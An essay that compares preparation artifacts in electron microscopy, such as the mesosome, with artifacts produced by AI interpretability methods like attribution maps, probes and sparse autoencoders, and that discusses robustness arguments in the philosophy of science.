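# Preparation artifacts in microscopy as a model for artifacts of AI interpretability methods

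## Preparing a specimen and reading a network

A preparation artifact is a structure in a microscope image that comes from the treatment of the specimen but that an observer mistakes for part of the specimen. Biologists usually have to harden tissue, remove its water, slice it and stain it before they can view it under a powerful microscope, and these steps leave traces. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, have a similar difficulty. A large network consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so researchers apply a method that returns something readable, such as a heat map, a test score or a list of concepts. Anything they find in that result could come from the network or from the method.

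Electron micrographs taken of bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s show pockets of folded membrane, which biologists named mesosomes. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls looking for them in *Bacillus subtilis* cells frozen without chemicals and finding none. The folds appeared when the cells were treated with osmium tetroxide, a standard fixative, before freezing.

The other example comes from an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Pythia-6.9B, an open model with about 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, while those numbers were still at their random starting values. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity of the first into a long list of separate patterns. Another language model then described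 each pattern in words. The description "the token 'old' indicating age" scored 0.971 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Another description, about established guidelines, regulations or standards, scored 0.842.

The descriptions have some basis, since the first pattern does respond to "old", but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned something about age. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a basic sort of computation, because it passes on structure already in the text, and that the autoencoder may accurately reflect this computation. So it can be hard to tell what belongs to the specimen even where the answer looks obvious. Neither Nanninga nor Heap and colleagues draw the parallel between bacteria and language models.

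Definitions of "artifact" vary a little within microscopy. *Artifacts in Histological and Cytological Preparations*, by Rolls, Farmer and Hall, defines it as a structure not normally present in the living tissue. The *Artifacts* page of the Atlas of plant and animal histology counts any unwanted alteration caused by processing, including the loss of something that was there. A narrower working definition serves both microscopy and interpretability: an artifact is a structure in the result that comes from the preparation or the analysis and that someone mistakes for a property of the specimen. The specimen is a cell or tissue in microscopy and a neural network in interpretability, and the preparation is everything that happens between the specimen and the picture.

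### From tissue to picture

*Ultrastructure of macromolecular assemblies contributing to bacterial spore resistance* describes a full modern procedure for preparing *Bacillus subtilis* for electron microscopy. The researchers froze the cells at −196 °C under a pressure of 210 megapascals, kept them for 80 hours at −90 °C in acetone with osmium tetroxide, and warmed them in stages. They then soaked the cells in resin, hardened it at 60 °C for 48 hours, cut slices 70 nanometres thick and stained these with uranium and lead salts. The specimen in the electron beam is therefore a slice of plastic containing osmium, uranium and lead, in a pattern that follows the bacterium's structure if the preparation worked.

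Damage can start before any of this. Forceps crush soft tissue, and no later step repairs it. Even a three-minute delay after death is enough to change the shape of the villi, the small projections that line the intestine, according to the Atlas of plant and animal histology.

**Fixing** stops decay and holds the parts of the cell in place. Formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde link neighbouring proteins together, while osmium tetroxide reacts with the fats in membranes. But the fixative is applied in a solution, and water crosses a membrane towards the side with more dissolved material. According to *Histology Artifacts*, a UNSW Embryology teaching page, cells shrink and the spaces between them widen if the solution is too concentrated, and cells swell if it is too dilute.

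Shrinkage can also explain how a chemical fixative makes a fold. If a compartment loses water while the membrane around it keeps its area, the excess membrane buckles. A sphere that loses half its volume needs only about 63 percent of its old surface, so more than a third of the membrane is excess. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* proposes this mechanism for certain membrane stacks inside cells, which were convoluted after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. It draws on earlier work on endosomes, small sacs that carry material into a cell. In that work, aldehyde fixation reduced the endosomes' volume without changing the length of their outer membrane. Endosomes looked round and taut after freezing, but irregular after fixation, with broad tubes sticking out. Shrinkage of the stacks themselves is still only inferred from the endosome results.

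**Dehydrating** comes next because most electron microscopes hold the specimen in a vacuum, where liquid water would boil away. *Guidelines for a Morphometric Analysis of Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic Cells* describes the usual procedure, a series of baths with increasing concentrations of ethanol, the last containing no water. Tissue for the light microscope also needs dehydrating because it is usually embedded in paraffin wax, which does not mix with water. Technicians therefore replace the water with alcohol, the alcohol with a solvent such as xylene, and the xylene with wax. Any remaining water keeps the wax out, and the poorly filled regions tear away from the surrounding tissue when it is cut. Too much dehydration makes the tissue brittle.

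Specimens for the scanning electron microscope, which shows surfaces, usually aren't embedded in wax or resin. **Drying** damages them instead. As a liquid evaporates from a soft surface, its surface tension pulls on whatever it still touches. *An Improved SEM Preparation Workflow for Plasma Membrane Imaging* reports that in cultured human cells air-dried from ethanol, this pull collapsed membranes, wrinkled surfaces, flattened cell bodies in places and made fine protrusions disappear. Someone who saw only those images might describe the cells as smooth and flat. The cells kept their shape better when dried from hexamethyldisilazane (HMDS), which has a surface tension of about 18 millinewtons per metre, compared with 22 for ethanol.

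Sources disagree about why HMDS helps. *An Improved SEM Preparation Workflow* attributes the benefit to high vapour pressure and fast evaporation. *Scanning electron microscopy preparation of the cellular actin cortex* gives nearly the same vapour pressure but calls it low and attributes the benefit to slow drying. Ethanol has a higher vapour pressure than HMDS, which favours the second account. Technicians can therefore have a reliable remedy for an artifact without an agreed explanation of why it works.

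Critical point drying is a more thorough remedy because no liquid surface passes through the specimen. *Bio-imaging with the helium-ion microscope* explains that the technician replaces the ethanol with carbon dioxide and raises it to 31 °C and 7.4 megapascals, beyond which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. When the pressure then falls at constant temperature, the carbon dioxide leaves as a gas. The study of the actin cortex, the mesh of protein fibres under a cell's outer membrane, still had to count artifactual holes more than 110 nanometres wide after both kinds of drying. One possible cause is leftover water or ethanol. Water reaches its critical point only at 374 °C, so any trace of it still turns from liquid to gas in the ordinary, destructive way.

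**Embedding** gives soft tissue enough support for slicing. Wax or liquid resin seeps into the spaces that water once filled and then sets. If it sets harder than the tissue, the slices break and fold. If the tissue dries out before the wax gets in, air bubbles form that later look like empty cavities with a rim of compressed tissue.

**Cutting** slices sections from the block with a blade. A blade that is blunt or at the wrong angle pushes the material before cutting it, which compresses the section, usually more in its soft regions than in its hard ones. A round object can become oval as a result. A dent in the blade's edge leaves stripes across the whole section.

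**Staining** supplies the contrast. Cells consist mostly of light elements, which scatter electrons weakly. Nanninga notes that electron microscopy needs heavy elements to form an image, so the picture shows where metal settled. Light microscopy uses dyes instead, which can crystallise and leave coloured specks on the tissue. Artifacts from different steps also build on each other. A fold caused by bad embedding holds extra dye and shows up as a dark band, which looks like a region with unusual chemistry.

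The UNSW page gives students a rule: "In histology, if it looks interesting, it is probably an artefact!" All of these artifacts can occur even when the technician is careful. *Apparent size and morphology of bacterial microcompartments varies with technique* compared accepted methods on the same protein shells, which some bacteria use to enclose chemical reactions. The shells looked more collapsed after one common staining procedure and more inflated after critical point drying, and a metal coat thicker than 6 nanometres hid part of their surface.

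### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. It runs in layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies them by a table of numbers W, adds another list b, and passes the result through a fixed function g:

h = g(Wx + b)

The entries of W and b are the weights. They start out random, and training gradually changes them until the final output is useful, for example until a language model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. After training, they stay the same for every input. The list h, the layer's activation, changes with the input. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and then has its own activation at every layer.

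Researchers can read a network's weights and activations exactly, but these numbers have no labels. The three methods below are ways to supply labels. Each involves a series of choices, much as preparing tissue does.

### Gradient attribution maps

An attribution map gives every part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Suppose an image classifier computes a score S(x) for "dog" from an image x with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest gradient map is

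Mᵢ(x) = | ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ |

that is, how fast the dog score changes when pixel i changes by a very small amount. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive. *Deep Learning in Electron Microscopy* (2020), a review for microscopists, lists maps of this kind among the most popular ways of explaining a network. It also mentions that some electron microscopists are apprehensive about using neural networks at all, because they cannot interpret them.

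The researcher first chooses the output to explain. The raw score for "dog" and the final probability of "dog" give different maps because the probability also rises when the score for "cat" falls. A bright spot on the probability map may therefore mark evidence about cats.

Using the derivative is another choice. It measures only how the output responds to an infinitesimal change around one image, which is less than most readers of the map want to know. Take a toy network with one input and the output S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the map would be black, although setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A common variant multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, which tends to give sharper-looking maps. In the toy case the result is still zero. Multiplying by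 the pixel value also means that edges and outlines can appear in the map because they are in the photograph, regardless of what the network did with them.

Displaying the map requires further choices. A colour pixel has three values, which someone must either add up or reduce to the largest. Software often smooths the map and scales its values so that the highest appears white. This scaling makes a map of tiny, meaningless differences look as crisp as a map of large ones. Finally, viewers add their own interpretation when they recognise the outline of a dog and find the explanation reasonable.

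### Linear probes

A probe asks whether some property can be read out of the activations. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, say film reviews marked positive (y = 1) or negative (y = 0), records the activation h for each, and trains a small classifier on those records:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and p(h) is the estimated probability that the review is positive. Training adjusts w and b, and leaves the network alone, to reduce the average error

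−[ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ]

often with an extra term λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. For a quantity such as the latitude of a city, the probe predicts w·h + b directly and minimises the squared error. High accuracy on inputs that were not part of the training data is the finding.

The probe must be tested on unseen inputs because it is trained too. The language model BERT-base has 768 numbers in each activation. With 300 reviews, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate the two groups perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the training examples would then show only that there were more dimensions than reviews. Testing on held-out reviews removes this artifact, but a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one brings a little of it back.

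The remaining choices determine what information the probe can read. Reviews differ in length, so researchers often average the activations over all tokens, which discards most of the word order and leaves something close to a list of the words used. The word "wonderful" alone is evidence of a positive review. Its embedding enters at the bottom of the network, and some trace of it will remain in higher layers almost regardless of what those layers compute. A probe can therefore succeed by using information that the network only passes along from its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, describes the resulting mistake of measuring whether a concept can be read out linearly and then reporting that the network computes it.

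Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank the claims that such methods can support, from the presence of a property in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. They put a successful probe near the bottom. That seems right, and it is no objection to probes as long as people use them only to support claims at that level.

### Sparse autoencoders

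Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe for it, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the properties by itself. This is useful because single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, often make no sense on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team hypothesized that a network represents more properties, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. An SAE is trained to find a dictionary of these directions.

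It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets b and cᵢ so as to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

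L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths and so drives most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent does not necessarily correspond to a feature that the network itself uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

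The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. The number of concepts a layer is said to "contain" would therefore mostly reflect the dictionary size the researcher chose. They also chose the text that produced the roughly 8 billion activations. During training, when a latent stopped responding to anything, they reset it to match inputs that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

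Some effects of the penalty follow directly from the formula. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one latent's direction with strength a. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best value is f = a − λ/2, so every reported strength is too low by the same amount. A more serious distortion can arise when two features occur together, each with strength 1, along perpendicular directions. Two separate latents can reconstruct the sum at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct it just as well with strength √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two features often coincide, the loss is lower with a latent for the combination, even if the network handles the two separately. The combined latent would then be an artifact in the strict sense of the working definition, something like the buckled membrane, because the preparation produced it.

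Later designs change the pressure without removing it. Heap and colleagues used a version that drops the λ term and keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each activation. This avoids the shrinkage, but a combined latent still uses one of the 32 places, while two separate latents would use two.

At this stage a latent is only a list of numbers, and a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to name them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a simple version of this procedure to a network's neurons. A model reads the passages where a neuron was most active and writes a description. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages by whether the neuron is active, which it is in ten of them. The auto-interpretability score is the share the model sorts correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a network designed for sparse activity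 averaged 0.866, and those in a small ordinary network averaged 0.565. Heap and colleagues scored SAE latents with a variant called fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

Labelling can add meaning that the latent lacks. In the untrained Pythia model, one latent is described as "old", indicating age, but one of its strongest examples is the middle of the surname Bartholdy. The latent responds to the three letters, and the language model that wrote the description added the idea of age. Likewise, the latent described as "established guidelines, regulations, or standards" responds to the word "rules". Labelling can also lose meaning. In the trained version of the same model, Heap and colleagues list a latent whose top examples all concern Procter & Gamble. Its description mentions only short fragments of words, and it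 scored 0.713.

A good score shows that the description predicts when a latent is active, but not whether or how later layers use that activity. Shi and colleagues warn that a network need not use a feature that has a good description.

### Anthropic's microscope

People have compared interpretability methods with microscopes for some time, in more than one sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "microscope AI" for an approach in which the network is more like the lens than the specimen, because scientists train it on a body of data and then study it to learn about the data.

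Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (27 March 2025) treats the network as a specimen. It describes an attempt, inspired by neuroscience, to build "a kind of AI microscope", and presents findings from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as "AI biology". It also warns, as a microscopist might, that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that the mechanisms researchers see "may have some artifacts based on our tools" that do not reflect what happens in the underlying model.

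The tool's design helps explain the warning. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that the researchers trace the computation in a "replacement model" rather than in the original network. In this model, a more interpretable component replaces certain parts of the original and is trained to imitate them. If the imitation reaches the right answer by a different route, the trace will show that route instead of the one the original network took. Resin that replaces a cell's water carries a comparable risk, though Anthropic does not make that comparison.

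Anthropic's article gives the warning in one sentence and leaves the details of the method's limitations to two technical papers. Based on a brief search, nobody appears to have published a step-by-step comparison of specimen preparation in microscopy with an interpretability method. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations liken the study of AI models to biology in general terms, because the mechanisms in both emerge without anyone programming them.

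*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closest to a worked-out comparison, but it draws on brain imaging rather than microscopy. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. Their standard analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper compares this result to interpretability methods that return explanations where there is nothing to explain. However, the salmon's false signal came from the statistics after the scan, not from fixing, drying, slicing or staining the fish.

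## How microscopists settled two disputed structures

Biologists treated mesosomes as a normal part of many bacteria for about two decades before deciding that the fixative had made them. Until the 1950s, many biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a stack of membranes in animal and plant cells, was a staining artifact, but it turned out to be real. The evidence for the two structures looked more alike at the time than it does now.

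### First sightings and proposed functions

Chapman and Hillier were the first to see the structures, in thin sections of *Bacillus cereus* published in 1953. They called them peripheral bodies, but their images were not sharp enough to show that the bodies consisted of membrane. In 1958 Ryter and colleagues refined osmium tetroxide fixation and embedding enough to produce thin sections of bacteria reliably. In 1960 Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who headed the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam, preferred "chondrioid" because she thought the bodies were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

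The most influential proposal was that mesosomes took part in cell division. A dividing bacterium has to move two copies of its DNA apart without the machinery that animal cells use for this. In 1963 Jacob and colleagues suggested that the DNA is attached to the cell membrane and that new membrane, growing between the two points of attachment, separates the copies. Sections of *Bacillus subtilis* seemed to show the attachment, since the mesosomes touched the region containing the DNA. In a model based on Ryter's serial sections, the mesosome holds the DNA to the membrane and then splits in two, and each half takes one copy with it. As Nanninga recounts, *Escherichia coli* had no mesosomes of this kind, which suggested that its DNA was attached to the membrane directly. Membrane growth could evidently separate the DNA without mesosomes, and perhaps this should have raised more doubt about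 their role than it did.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore report in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* that by 1974 biologists had also linked mesosomes to energy production, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. They add that biologists had inferred most of these functions from the number and position of mesosomes in specialised cells, or in cells at a particular stage of growth. Biochemists could contribute little because they need a marker to purify a structure, an enzyme or other chemical that occurs only there, and nobody had found one for the mesosome.

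### Leaving out the fixative

Freeze-fracturing let microscopists look inside a cell without fixing it chemically. They froze living cells, broke them open in a vacuum, coated the broken surface with metal and examined the metal replica. The inventors found that frozen yeast cells could keep growing after they thawed. This was a good reason, independent of the images, to trust the freezing step.

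At first, freeze-etching appeared to support the existence of the mesosome. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, described the inner and outer surfaces of the mesosome's envelope, working mainly from unfixed cells. By 1971, a direct comparison had found only a few mesosomes in young unfixed cells but many in cells fixed in osmium tetroxide before freezing. Nanninga suggested either that mesosomes exist in living cells but need a fixative to stabilise them, or that the fixative disturbs the cell's membrane metabolism and causes mesosomes to form.

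Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Nanninga admits to softening the last sentence of the 1971 paper, which recommends only "some care" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed material. The doubts were also awkward within the Amsterdam laboratory. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by another member of the laboratory, recalls that van Iterson took pictures of DNA threads running towards the membrane as confirmation of Jacob's model, and that Nanninga was sceptical.

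Higgins and Daneo-Moore then counted mesosomes in a different bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. For each treatment they examined at least 50 cells that had broken lengthwise near the middle, usually from two separate experiments.

| Treatment before freezing | Fractured cells with a mesosome |
|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| None, centrifuged at 37 °C | 2% |
| Poured over ice | 6% |
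| Swirled in an ice bath | 13% |
| Glycerol added at 37 °C | 27% |
| Poured over ice, then glycerol added | 50% |
| Osmium tetroxide, best fractures | 65% |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72% |

On average, mesosomes were about 92 percent rarer in unfixed cells than in fixed ones. Thin sections and fractures of cells treated with the same fixative gave almost the same figures, 78 percent after glutaraldehyde and 66 to 68 percent after osmium tetroxide.

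Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded from these numbers that mesosomes were real. They explained the missing ones by arguing that a fracture reveals a mesosome only when it runs along the surface of the membrane and leaves a bump or a hollow. A fracture that goes straight across leaves something hard to tell from the surrounding cell contents. They proposed that unfixed mesosomes usually break across, and that fixatives and glycerol make them break along the surface. Their best evidence was that glycerol, without any fixative, produced mesosomes in up to half of the cells, in roughly the usual places.

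They also tested whether the treatments had this effect on the bacterium's cell membrane, and found no change in how it broke. Their explanation works only if the mesosome membrane responds differently. This is possible, because one study they cite had found the two membranes chemically different, and the membranes' surroundings in the cell also differ. But the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism was unknown. Glycerol is also a treatment, so a cell in a 20 percent solution of it is disturbed even though it is unfixed. The result therefore fits a structure that several kinds of disturbance can produce.

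They also drew on earlier work in which they had blocked protein synthesis with the antibiotic chloramphenicol while DNA synthesis continued. The average area of mesosome membrane in a section rose by about 85 percent, and they took this response to the state of the cell as a sign that mesosomes are real. But the state of the cell may also affect how its membrane responds to a fixative, so the same preparation can produce artifacts of different sizes in cells that already differed.

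Their test of Nanninga's second explanation was more decisive, though narrow. They gave the bacteria radioactive building blocks and found that both fixatives rapidly stopped the synthesis of DNA, protein and membrane material, so a cell could not grow a mesosome during fixation. Because folding requires no synthesis, the test leaves open whether existing membrane could fold up, as it does when a compartment shrinks inside an unchanged envelope.

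Higgins and Daneo-Moore analysed only clean fractures with finely grained contents, explaining that smeared fractures rarely showed mesosomes. Most osmium-fixed cells fractured badly. The 65 percent in the table comes from the best fractures, and in most experiments the figure was between 8 and 14 percent. Smeared fractures may well be a bad place to look for anything, but it matters for the later philosophical dispute that the agreement between fractures and sections of osmium-fixed cells depends on a choice the two researchers justified partly by its result.

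### Frozen sections and the verdict

Paper titles from the mid-1970s show that the field was divided over mesosomes. In 1975 Greenawalt and Whiteside published a review called "Mesosomes: Membranous Bacterial Organelles". A year later Silva and colleagues asked whether mesosomes were "Real Structures or Artifacts", and reported extensive microscopic and biochemical experiments on how mesosome structure varied with chemical fixation. By 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy were calling them "Method Dependent Artifacts".

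The objection remained that a mesosome could be present but invisible if it fractured the wrong way. Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, avoided this problem by cutting frozen bacteria into sections and viewing them while they were still frozen. They used no fixative or stain and did not remove the water. Glucose protected the cells from freezing damage. The knife caused considerable damage, but its marks were recognisable because they followed the direction of the cut. They concluded that mesosomes are artifacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation".

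A structure missing from a frozen section may still be present in the cell. The same study reports that the bacterial nucleoid, the region that holds the DNA, is clear in conventional preparations, but in cells frozen while growing it appears only as an ill-defined area about as dense as its surroundings, even though those cells contain DNA. It was therefore reasonable for Higgins and Daneo-Moore to object that the fixative might have revealed the mesosome without creating it, as it does with the nucleoid.

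The objection fails for mesosomes because they consist of membrane, and the frozen sections showed membranes well elsewhere in the cell. Dubochet and colleagues could resolve the bacterial envelope to about 3 nanometres, and in *Staphylococcus aureus* they saw a membrane 5.5 nanometres thick. A large pocket of folded membrane should have been visible in such pictures, so its absence counts as evidence against mesosomes.

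Fractures and frozen sections both require freezing, which might itself destroy mesosomes. The table makes this less likely, since 72 percent of the cells that Higgins and Daneo-Moore fixed in glutaraldehyde and then froze still showed them. Freezing could conceivably destroy only unfixed mesosomes, but it would have to leave the other membranes intact.

Later studies have reported such folds in damaged bacteria. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* describes *Bacillus subtilis* grown for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, a toxin from a bacterium that lives inside an insect. Mesosome-like structures were common in treated cells, and filled some of them, but were not conspicuous in untreated cells. *Mechanism of action of sprG1-encoded type I toxins in Staphylococcus aureus* reports similar structures 20 minutes after the bacteria began overproducing two small proteins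 that damage the bacteria's membranes. *Potential antivirulence and antibiofilm activities of sub-MIC of oxacillin* reports them in the same species after treatment with an antibiotic at an eighth of the dose that stops growth.

The diaphorin study accepts that mesosomes are fixation artifacts and still treats their frequency as a sign of membrane damage. These positions are compatible because an artifact can give information about a specimen without showing its structure accurately. If treated and untreated cells are prepared the same way and only the treated cells have many folds, the treatment has changed the membrane. The comparison cannot establish whether the folds existed before fixation or whether the treatment weakened the membrane so that it folded more easily during fixation.

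A few researchers still regard mesosomes as organelles. In *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2017) call them unique membranous structures that should be involved in several fundamental processes, and link them to hydrogen peroxide. Hydrogen peroxide can damage membranes, so this association would fit the damage explanation at least as well. The frozen sections are harder to reconcile with the organelle view.

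### The Golgi apparatus

More than a century ago, the Italian physician Camillo Golgi soaked tissue in metal salts and described a network inside nerve cells. The metal blackened some structures and left others clear, and nobody fully understood why. Doubters reasonably suggested that silver or osmium settled on different things in different kinds of cell and only gave the impression of a single organelle.

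Kondo and Hipkaeo's history of early electron microscopy, *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days* (2025), notes that Palade and Claude argued in 1949 that the Golgi apparatus was an artifact. They thought it consisted of myelin figures, which are layered shapes that fatty material can form during preparation. Palade and Claude later shared a Nobel Prize for work that relied heavily on what the Golgi apparatus does.

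The first electron micrographs did not help much. In 1945 Porter and colleagues examined whole cultured cells, which were thin enough at the edges for electrons to pass through, and saw dense angular bodies, in some cells grouped near the nucleus. They identified the bodies as the Golgi apparatus by their size, distribution and apparent affinity for osmium. But the osmium made the bodies so dark that nobody could see inside them.

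Thin sections resolved the dispute in the 1950s. Several groups, among them Dalton and Felix in the United States and Sjöstrand and Hanzon in Sweden, found flattened sacs, small vesicles and larger vacuoles, all bounded by membrane. Osmium from the old staining method collected in the flattened sacs. This connected the new images to the black network that Golgi had seen, because it showed where the metal went to produce it. According to Kondo and Hipkaeo, no doubts remained that the Golgi apparatus existed.

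Nobody in the 1950s had run a test that the Golgi apparatus passed and the mesosome failed. Microscopists usually fixed thin sections of both with osmium tetroxide. Kondo and Hipkaeo list the rules of thumb that microscopists used to recognise a real structure: it recurs whatever the preparation and cell type, it is compatible with known physics, and it often has a regular pattern. They also half-seriously propose beauty as the ultimate criterion. By the late 1960s the mesosome did well on most of these rules. It recurred in several species, it often sat at the wall forming between two daughter cells, and after osmium fixation its membranes could lie in tight layers like an onion's.

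The history of the ribosome, the particle in which cells make protein, shows more clearly what was missing. Ribosomes appeared in early micrographs as tiny dense grains, and osmium had a reputation for leaving small deposits where there had been nothing. Microscopists therefore fixed cells with aldehydes alone. The cells looked poorly preserved, but the grains were still there, in the expected numbers and places. Meanwhile, biochemists broke open unfixed cells, spun the contents in a centrifuge and recovered RNA-rich particles of about the same size.

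The mesosome never acquired evidence of this sort. It had no chemical marker, its proposed functions were inferred mostly from its location, and its numbers fell sharply in unfixed cells. The Golgi apparatus did, though mostly after the 1950s. Biologists isolated its membranes and identified enzymes concentrated in them, traced newly made proteins through its sacs, and eventually watched it in living cells with fluorescent labels. Their confidence in the 1950s was therefore correct but somewhat stronger than the evidence justified. It was still better supported than the early confidence in mesosomes, because biologists had linked the Golgi apparatus to an older method, which used different chemistry in the case of silver, and could explain how that method produced its image.

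### What agreement among methods is worth

Scientists often argue that a structure must be real because several methods show it, which philosophers call a robustness argument. Ian Hacking gave a well-known version, the argument from coincidence, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). His example is dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear in matching positions on a labelled grid under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The electron microscope forms its image from electrons that pass through the cell, while the fluorescence microscope uses light emitted by a dye. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two such different physical processes kept producing the same artifact.

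How strong the argument is depends on the word "different", and a little arithmetic makes this clear. Suppose that each of three methods has a 20 percent chance of showing a structure that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three show it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than one in a hundred. Now suppose that they use the same fixative, that this fixative has a 15 percent chance of creating the structure, and that whatever it creates appears in all three. Each method then needs only a further 5.9 percent chance of erring on its own to bring its total back to 20 percent. The chance that all three are wrong together becomes

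0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

which is almost nineteen times as high. A fourth or a fortieth method with the same fixative would never bring it below 15 percent. Looking at each method's error rate separately would not reveal the difference, since the rate is 20 percent in both cases.

In "Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes" (1993), the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome as a test case for robustness and concluded that robustness had failed. For some 15 years, microscopists had prepared bacteria by various techniques and taken the results as evidence for mesosomes, but they then decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen also saw in the episode what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress, in which researchers judge whether an experiment worked by whether it gave the right result, even though the right result is what they are disputing.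 As a small example, Higgins and Daneo-Moore chose clean fractures partly because mesosomes showed up in them.

Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, uses the same case to defend the robustness argument. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, summarises the defence as the claim that microbiologists used robust reasoning to refute the mesosome, or at least could have. Another possible reply to Rasmussen is that the techniques supporting the mesosome were not independent, so their agreement was never robust evidence for it.

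For *Streptococcus faecalis*, Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought it important that thin sections and freeze fractures gave similar results for cells "fixed in a like manner". After fixation, one technique embeds and slices the cell, while the other freezes and breaks it. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that slicing didn't create the mesosomes, but it doesn't show whether the fixative did, because both sets of cells had been fixed before the techniques diverged. When the cells are grouped by fixation instead of by technique, the frequency of mesosomes drops from around 70 percent in one group to around 5 percent in the other.

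Hudson rejects Culp's account and doubts that robustness has much value as evidence. Hudson's alternative is "reliable process reasoning", in which microbiologists first establish that a process, such as rapid freezing, gives a trustworthy image of a cell, and then believe what that process shows. One reliable process can then outweigh any number of unreliable ones that agree. Rasmussen argued in 2001 that the methods of microbiologists had been in flux. In response, Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, reexamined the same research articles and found reliable process reasoning throughout.

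Hudson's view has a good deal of historical support. Microscopists spent years in the 1960s working out what freeze-fracturing does to a membrane. The technique's inventors believed the break ran along one side of the membrane or the other. Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it splits the membrane down the middle, and took some time to persuade people. Nanninga made replicas of both halves of the same broken bacteria. The first attempt to match them involved laying out photographs of the two sets, each covering about ten square metres, on the library floor and searching them until one bacterium turned up in both. Nanninga also thawed fractured cells and cut them into thin sections, and the results confirmed Branton's view. This work examined what freeze-fracturing does without assuming an answer about mesosomes.

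Robustness and reliable process reasoning are probably closer to each other than the dispute suggests. To know whether two methods are independent, one has to know what each does to the cell, which is knowledge about processes. When Higgins and Daneo-Moore objected that fractures can miss a mesosome, they questioned the reliability of a process. Frozen sections addressed the objection by providing a second process without the same weakness, which looks a lot like robustness.

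Rasmussen's criticism holds against anyone who simply counts agreeing methods. It also raises a practical difficulty for anyone who relies on independent methods, since a microscopist in 1965 could not easily tell which differences between preparations mattered. But microscopists could escape the regress by testing a preparation method in a way that had nothing to do with the disputed structure. The survival of the thawed yeast cells was such a test of freezing.

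### Two methods that both assume sparsity

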